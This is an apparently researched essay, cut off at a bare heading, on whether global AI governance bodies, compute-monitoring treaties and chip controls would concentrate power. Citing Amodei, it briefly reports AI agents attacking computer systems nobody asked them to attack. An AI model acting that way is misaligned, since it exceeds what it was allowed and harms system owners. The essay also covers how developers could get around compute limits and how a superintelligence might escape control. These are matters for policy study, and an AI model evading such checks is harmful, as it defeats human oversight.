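# Would global AI governance institutions create dangerous concentrations of power?

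## Which global AI bodies have been proposed, and what powers would they hold?

A global AI body is any international institution with a role in artificial intelligence, ranging from advisory panels to authorities that can ban or build AI systems. Some researchers, company leaders and governments want a strong one because they do not expect competing companies and states to restrain themselves. They worry most about frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). Critics reply that an institution able to restrain everyone else would also need to be restrained, and that there might be no one outside it who could do so.

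Much of the dispute is about concentration of power, where a few people or one institution can decide for everyone else and others cannot easily check, remove or escape them. Capture is a separate problem in which an institution comes to serve the companies, states or factions that its founders wanted it to restrain. It can happen even to a weak agency, such as a standards committee whose rules favor its largest members. A single point of failure is one part of a system whose corruption or error brings down the whole. A world laboratory with a monopoly could fail in this way through an engineering mistake, even if nobody had abused its power or captured it.

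In July 2023, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an early survey of the options. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a partnership with companies, would develop advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring safety researchers together and supply them with compute, the specialised chips and processing used to train and run AI models.

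A literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, *International AI Institutions*, later counted forty-nine proposals for new bodies and sorted them by function into seven models. It also lists alternatives that need no new body, such as domestic rules with effects abroad, and warns that states have lately tended to extend old institutions instead of founding new ones. Sorting by function is useful for designing an institution, but what a body could make a state do matters more for the question of concentrated power. By that measure, the proposals fall into four levels: advice, inspection, prohibition and joint development.

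### Advice and discussion

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The panel released its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to children and women, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Their account is friendly, since they write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had urged the UN to set up an international panel.

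Neither UN body can issue binding orders. The panel's influence depends on whether governments believe its findings, and the comparison with its usual model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is only partly encouraging. *International AI Institutions* cites a critic who says that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC. Scientists also agree less about some AI risks than about the climate, and researchers on digital technology often lack access to companies' data. António Guterres, the panel's sponsor, is stepping down as secretary-general after a decade, and his successor will decide how strongly to support the panel.

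China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. These announcements don't mention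 any right to inspect or forbid anything, or a date for the agreement to enter into force.

### Standards and inspection

Proposals for a stronger global AI body usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its inspectors carry out verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that parties keep to an agreement.

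Proposals for global AI bodies vary considerably in how much coercive power they imply. In April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for a global, neutral and non-profit International Agency for AI. Governments, large technology firms, non-profit groups and academics would guide the agency, which would look for technical and political answers to problems such as misinformation. Marcus and Reuel largely left open what coercive powers it would have.

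OpenAI made a more specific proposal a month later. In "Governance of superintelligence", Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not face such burdens. The three also wanted the agency to leave some matters to individual countries, such as what an AI may say. Critics suspected that OpenAI, as a market leader, wanted rules that would hold back its rivals.

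*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how such an agency could get states to join. Governments would first regulate frontier training at home, with risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would put strong pressure on states to join because so few manufacturers make the chips. The goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. This also raises a concern about concentrated power, because the few states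 that host those manufacturers would control access to the chips, whatever the agency's charter said. Belfield grants that the scheme would be much less effective if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for large stocks of chips.

Inspection can also turn into licensing. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a survey paper from the US research institute RAND, outlines an IAEA-like body that keeps a registry of approved operators, visits training facilities and receives real-time reports from running systems. This regime would deliberately confine the most advanced models to a smaller set of approved institutions. Through the registry, the agency would decide who may hold the technology, even if it never built or banned a model.

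The newest proposal at this level comes from governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This wording is cautious, because enabling verification is a weaker power than inspecting, and a body that convenes states leaves them to decide how to respond.

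### Prohibition and joint development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It therefore considers an inspectorate that lets development continue under supervision too weak. Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a compute limit, restrict research that could get around the limit, and monitor large clusters of AI chips. The coalition could enforce the ban with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

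Other proposals would have states build AI together. "CERN for AI" is the common name for a publicly funded international laboratory, after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some versions would concentrate on safety research and others would train frontier models. Sargent and colleagues mention that the laboratory might also run cutting-edge systems for its members. Most versions would let private companies keep working alongside it. Belfield proposes a narrower partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects.

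Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023 with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else from the start.

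| Level | Body or proposal | What it could do | Who would control it | Could a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and discussion | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Report on evidence, host debate | UN member states, with independent experts on the panel | Yes; neither body can bind a state |
| Advice and discussion | WAICO | Harmonise technical standards, support open-source AI | Its member states, on China's initiative; voting rules not announced | Yes, by not joining |
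| Standards and inspection | Marcus and Reuel's agency | Develop policy and technical tools | Governments, firms, non-profits and academics together | Left open |
| Standards and inspection | OpenAI's authority | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | An international authority of unspecified make-up | Not for projects above the threshold, though OpenAI named no penalty |
| Standards and inspection | September 2026 call | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | UN member states | Left open |
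| Standards and inspection | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Monitor national regimes, cut off chip imports | Member states; chip-making countries would hold the main lever | Yes, at the price of advanced chips |
| Prohibition | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban large training runs and some research, monitor chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | A state could decline to sign, but not safely ignore the ban |
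| Joint development | CERN for AI | Carry out research, build and perhaps run AI | The states that fund it | Yes; most versions leave rivals lawful |
| Joint development | MAGIC | Build advanced AI as the sole lawful developer | Its member states | Members would give up their own projects, and the moratorium aims to stop outsiders too |

The proposals differ more in the last column than in the third. A state that dislikes the UN panel's findings can ignore them without consequences, so the panel can hardly concentrate power, though a faction could still bias its reports. Under Belfield's scheme, refusing does have consequences. The bodies proposed in MIRI's treaty and MAGIC would fail in their purpose if any capable state refused to take part, so both proposals include measures to keep states from opting out. The fourth column, on who would control each body, is the least complete because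 most proposals describe powers in more detail than votes, appointments or removal. *International AI Institutions* leaves even the choice between consensus and majority voting to later research.

### Where governments and companies stand

Twenty-two leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, had signed the September call when it appeared. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, had not signed, nor had those of Britain, France, India or Japan. Other leaders can still sign. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed two months after his country joined WAICO, so at least one government sees no need to choose between the call and WAICO.

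On 22 September 2026, the day after the call appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Guterres had asked the same assembly that day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with the leading countries sharing what they learn about safety. His best answer to the charge of globalism is his July statement in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).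 On that view, Trump's refusal leaves power with the few countries and companies that already have it, though Trump could reply that an American president at least answers to voters.

China says it prefers to govern AI through the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO does not fit neatly with that preference. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, calls it a push to shape governance outside the UN system, while the foreign ministry stresses that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Whether WAICO feeds into the UN's work or competes with it will depend partly on how much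 say members other than China get.

The fullest recent plan from a company leader is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei argues that the growth of AI capabilities must be slowed because AI is playing a growing part in building its own successors and because, in one incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and Anthropic has committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would seek what agreements they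 can with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei adds that the steps need not follow strictly in order. Still, the September call would involve all UN members from the start, whereas his sequence would let a few companies and democratic governments settle the first rules. Other countries may see that as the concentration of power they object to. But the embedded evaluators would provide practice in verification before any treaty depended on it.

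### What the public has been asked

The most recent American polls concern domestic rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In a forced choice, 66% chose mandatory safety standards and 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's. If that preference carried over to international bodies, it would favour an inspectorate over a prohibition.

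Three-quarters of respondents in a survey of 3,610 registered US voters favoured the United States working to create an international organisation "with intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects" that could cause international harm. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, conducted the survey online between 16 and 23 February 2024 for the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland. Respondents read a briefing and judged strongly stated arguments for and against each proposal before giving a final view. The word "intrusive" makes this a more demanding test of support than most. However, the result does not show how many respondents would let the organisation overrule their own government. The sample also came from opt-in panels, though the researchers weighted it to match the electorate.

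Sargent and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. They asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a type of institution, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one, even though 72% of the whole sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. The question measured trust in an operator, not willingness to give up national control. Some respondents may be unwilling to give it up, since those more worried about Chinese dominance leaned towards the US government or private firms. Their worry had no clear relation to support for a multinational partnership.

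## How much surveillance and force would a global limit on AI need?

A ban on dangerous AI would fail if one capable developer ignored it, so someone would have to find and stop violators. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for building the capacity to do this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he wrote about dangerous technology in general.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything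 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
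- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The remedy depends on who would cause the destruction. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it and did not fear punishment, the world would contain several thousand such people. Police would have to catch them before they acted, which is why Bostrom calls for preventive policing. If a weapon instead gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, governments themselves would have an incentive to attack. Watching citizens would not prevent that, so this case calls for global governance that can bind states. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in this class, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an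 unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival. Some dangers would need both preventive policing and global governance. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can send police or a drone. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of world GDP.

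Bostrom's figure of $140 per person is an assumption about future prices, and he does not say which measure of GDP he means. For the 2019 world population of about 7.7 billion, the cost would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and about 0.8% at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost was therefore below 1% of GDP, as he claimed, only at purchasing power parity. That measure is a reasonable guide to the wages of local monitoring staff, but less so to the cost of cameras and chips, which trade at world prices. Growth has since reduced the share at market rates to about 1% as well, so cost is not the plan's main weakness.

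Bostrom himself acknowledges the political dangers. Despots could use better surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. Even a surveillance system that a state built and left on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever gained control of it could switch it on.

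One of Bostrom's replies is that the surveillance system could run only if several independent parties all agreed, with each official seeing only the information needed for a decision. He grants that it is unclear how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. He also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. Waiting is risky, in his view, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a new danger might leave only days. But this argument depends on how likely the crisis is, because if it never comes, the early project will have added a risk of tyranny without forestalling anything worse.

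He writes that the hypothesis is a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, but he gives no overall verdict. He thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he regards as an open question. He also concedes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Any case for limiting concentrated power therefore has to rest on some other argument.

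The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Bostrom had said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance because they were already well known. Hanson answered that anyone looking for unappreciated benefits of governance should look for unappreciated harms too. He also said he had never seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. This is a good objection to people who say the danger is already growing, but past data cannot settle a claim about inventions that nobody has made yet. His third worry, which is harder to answer, is that it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more governance against an unlikely catastrophe that calls for less. A permanent world tyranny is a catastrophe of the second kind, and Bostrom offers no method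 for comparing the two.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom's hypothesis. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even with today's institutions. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He is still very reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes and suspects there are other ways out. If surveillance proves necessary, he wants research on whether it could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He sees plenty of room for improvement because few surveillance agencies have had much outside oversight or have shared their work among groups with different motives.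 He is also uneasy that technical solutions give power to the people who understand the technology, which applies to his own idea too.

### Watching chips instead of people

A global limit on AI might need much less surveillance than this. Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model. A small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Inspectors can look for buildings full of chips without listening to anyone's conversations. But the finished model can run on a few chips, and its owner can copy it like any other file. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem. Chip monitoring therefore works best before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

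The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and clusters of chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
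| Further training of a model older than the treaty with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. The ban would have applied to work that was already common, since between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. People could keep using these older models.

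Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to register and consolidate their large clusters. For runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree in writing at the training site, and the developer would have to report all its code and data. If someone suspected a secret site, the treaty's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. There could be at most 20 such inspections per country per year. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To detect each other's violations, they would depend on their own intelligence agencies, whose work the treaty protects, and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.

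The treaty would also involve monitoring people. Better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. That is far fewer than the billions of people tagged in Bostrom's scenario, but officials would be monitoring these staff because of what they know.

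As a last resort, a member state could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action if there were credible evidence that the project was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state would have to explain it publicly and could not use it as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action, but a state could act before the review. These provisions would also apply to countries that never signed. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and could still be attacked if it started again.

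Critics have accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, of authoritarianism since he wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a treaty that states enforce under known rules, not violence by individuals. In a fuller reply, Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course carries far more authoritarian risk. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to prepare for that. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would reduce abuse.

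The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. It is also in tension with MIRI's main fear, that nobody could control such a system. The draft also provides little multilateral control, since the Council can amend the treaty by its own consensus while other members may only make recommendations. Those members' main protection is the distrust between the United States and China.

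### What happens when the limits must fall

The more serious problem for the claim that chips are enough is that the number needed keeps shrinking. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the lower rate, work that now takes 16 H100s would fit on one after about two and a half years, and at the higher rate after about eight months. Inspectors would then have to track small businesses and university departments, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

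Detection also gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100, a range that includes their own limit of 16. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods, likewise finds that detecting hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail at lower thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways developers can get around a training limit, including running a model for longer on each problem and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

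MIRI would ban research into better algorithms. If the ban worked, the compute thresholds would not need to fall, and governments could monitor a few thousand specialists instead of millions of computer owners. Some evidence suggests that limits on chips would also help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency improved much more for developers training at the largest scale than for smaller ones. If so, the usual estimates of yearly efficiency gains exaggerate how fast small owners become dangerous, and a cap on compute could substantially slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

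That answer is weaker if AI systems can do the research, because, as Barnett points out, interviews with scientists would then achieve little. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much, so their treaty lets people keep running them. Amodei's 2026 essay describes AI's growing part in building its successors, which suggests that this judgement is out of date. By MIRI's own reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably have to include monitoring of how people use the strongest existing models, some of which run on clusters below the 16-chip limit.

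Enforcing a limit would become harder over time even if every country complied. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Compute keeps growing while both comply, so a country that cheated later could advance faster, and its rival would have less time to respond. Deterring cheating then requires either more monitoring each year or an earlier end to the pause. MIRI's draft could slow the growth in compute, because it lets the Council cap yearly production of AI chips. That would limit the monitoring needed by giving two governments control over the world's supply of these chips.

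### Objections to tracking chips

Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never impose a ban, because hardware that has spread widely is hard to recover. New chips would carry a tamper-resistant mechanism that confirmed their location. Governments would keep chip-making equipment in few countries and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. He thinks these steps would cost relatively little today. They could also help against smuggling in the nearer term. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Vinicius Santana Gomes, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

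Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. Barnett's proposal for location reporting has a similar weakness. Chips would have to confirm their location "in order to function", so anyone who could fake the signal could move a chip unseen, and anyone who could block it could switch the chip off. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions, but Scher and colleagues agree that current remote monitoring is probably insecure. They would start with on-site inspectors, which avoids the backdoor but intrudes more on the owner.

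Privacy advocates worry about how such a system would grow. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse took charge. A register of data centres reveals far less about private life than cameras do. But the objection becomes more serious as thresholds fall, and MIRI's inspectors would already see training data that may include health and banking records. The draft includes access logs and a ban on removing data from the site to address this.

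Most countries depend on AI models that others have trained and released for download. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count in which only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. If governments restrict downloadable models without offering an alternative, Gomes argues, users will turn to smugglers and unsupervised providers, and poorer countries will become more dependent on foreign companies. Barnett's plan to favour cloud rental over ownership would deepen this dependence. Yet Gomes supports checks built into chips, provided that a multilateral body comparable to the IAEA oversees them and models stay widely available. MIRI's two-member Council would not meet his condition of multilateral oversight unless other countries gained seats.

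### A switch that cannot choose

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a control that would give its holders less discretion. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He would turn to it only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that stopped the hardware unless several international bodies all provided new signatures every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one running without keeping them all running.

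Buterin's signatories could only let everything run or stop everything, so they could not treat people differently, which is a would-be tyrant's most useful tool. An authority that can license each data centre separately can shut down a rival, spare an ally and grant permission in return for obedience. MIRI's draft permits selective shutdowns, since the Council could remotely disable particular chips whose use it could not verify. Under Buterin's proposal, a government that used its influence over a signatory to hurt a competitor would lose its own data centres too.

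Some power to coerce would remain. Every signature is necessary, so any one body could threaten to halt the world's large-scale AI unless it got something in return. A body whose backers owned few chips would have the least to lose from doing so. Adding signatories makes it harder to keep AI running against someone's wishes, but it also means more bodies could make this threat. And if some countries made chips without the switch, a pause would stop only the other countries' AI.

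Timing is another difficulty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while compute keeps growing, then catches up quickly after the pause. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause lowers total risk if it starts immediately but raises it if it starts after about month 13. Buterin's pause is meant for a critical moment, which may come late. His version might do better than the model suggests, since shutting down most hardware would also limit use of the existing dangerous system. But the compute built up during the pause would still be available when it ended.

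Coinlive reported that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting and said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult in some way. His design would need little force on the day of a pause, because the machines stop unless they receive the signatures. But states would need to apply pressure, and perhaps force, much earlier, to get the trusted chip into every large data centre and to find those without it.

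## Could a global AI body become tyrannical or be captured?

Long before anyone proposed a global AI body, Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states, even at constant risk of war, were better than a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The American philosopher John Rawls adopted this argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with regions fighting to regain their freedom.

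Scholars disagree about what kind of world state Kant feared. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as objecting only to one that grew by conquest. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not think this made them all despotic. On Fang's reading, even a world republic that everyone had joined voluntarily would be dangerous. If Fang is right, founding a global authority by treaty would not by itself meet Kant's objection.

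The argument combines several dangers, and a global AI body might pose some of them without the others. One is the loss of rival states. Kant believed that the threat of war restrained rulers, because a strong state needs wealth and people create little wealth without some freedom. A ruler of the whole world would not face that pressure. Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, adds in an essay for the Cato Institute that the subjects of a world state would have no freer country to compare with their own, unlike Eastern Europeans under communism.

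Somin also worries that nobody could emigrate from a world state. Emigrating lets a person choose a government, whereas a single vote almost never changes an election. He concedes that such a state might let people move more freely between its regions.

Fang puts more weight on the distance between rulers and citizens. People tend to ignore remote decisions when they cannot see the effects on their own lives, which weakens the public criticism that Kant hoped would restrain rulers. Fang cites research showing that political participation falls as communities get larger. Fang thinks better communications would not necessarily help, because rulers have stronger motives than citizens to use new technology.

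Somin illustrates how a small danger accumulates by imagining a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century would be about 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that democracy would survive (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The 1% is hypothetical, however, and the same arithmetic applies to any single country, although no outside power could rescue a world state.

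### Thiel and the libertarians

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a religious version of this objection. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he described the Antichrist as a ruler who would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him calling Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. He repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and published an essay on the theme with Sam Wolfe that July.

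Much of the argument does not depend on the theology. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel calling one-world governance the "default political solution" people have for existential risks. Thiel worries that someone could take over the institutions people create out of fear of those risks. He also thinks that technological progress protects people from tyranny. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), he reasons that new technology keeps several powers competing, so a world that stopped inventing would drift towards a single ruler. This reasoning is doubtful for superintelligence, which might make its first owner too powerful for anyone to challenge.

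Thiel's description of his opponents is inaccurate. Bostrom warned that a captured world government could end political progress, and Yudkowsky wants a treaty between states. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. He adds that nobody can debate a particular rule in good faith once its supporters count as servants of the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interests do not refute his argument, however, and a world state could also benefit some of them. Palantir makes surveillance technology that such a state would want, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use it.

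Thiel's most useful point is that a world state could grow out of narrower arrangements. According to Reason, he sees its beginnings in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and he considers the United States both the natural candidate to run it and the centre of resistance to it. If he is right, a charter that limits a new AI agency would not remove the danger, because a powerful country could combine the agency's work with the controls it already has.

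Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He thinks it could restrict liberties, create hostility between countries and hold back inventions that would reduce other dangers. He prefers informal norms, many overlapping bodies and constant communication between governments and developers, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation.

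McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that a treaty would restrain the United States but would never bind illiberal states. This reconciles the objection that a global body would be tyrannical with the objection that it would be ignored. They also ask who would decide what "safe" means. Limits on what AI can do may also limit what people can say and learn, and Americans might have to give up some First Amendment protection. OpenAI's 2023 proposal partly addresses this concern by letting individual countries set the rules on what an AI may say. But it would be hard to leave those rules to countries if an international agency judged a model dangerous because of the information it gave.

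### When a body is not a government

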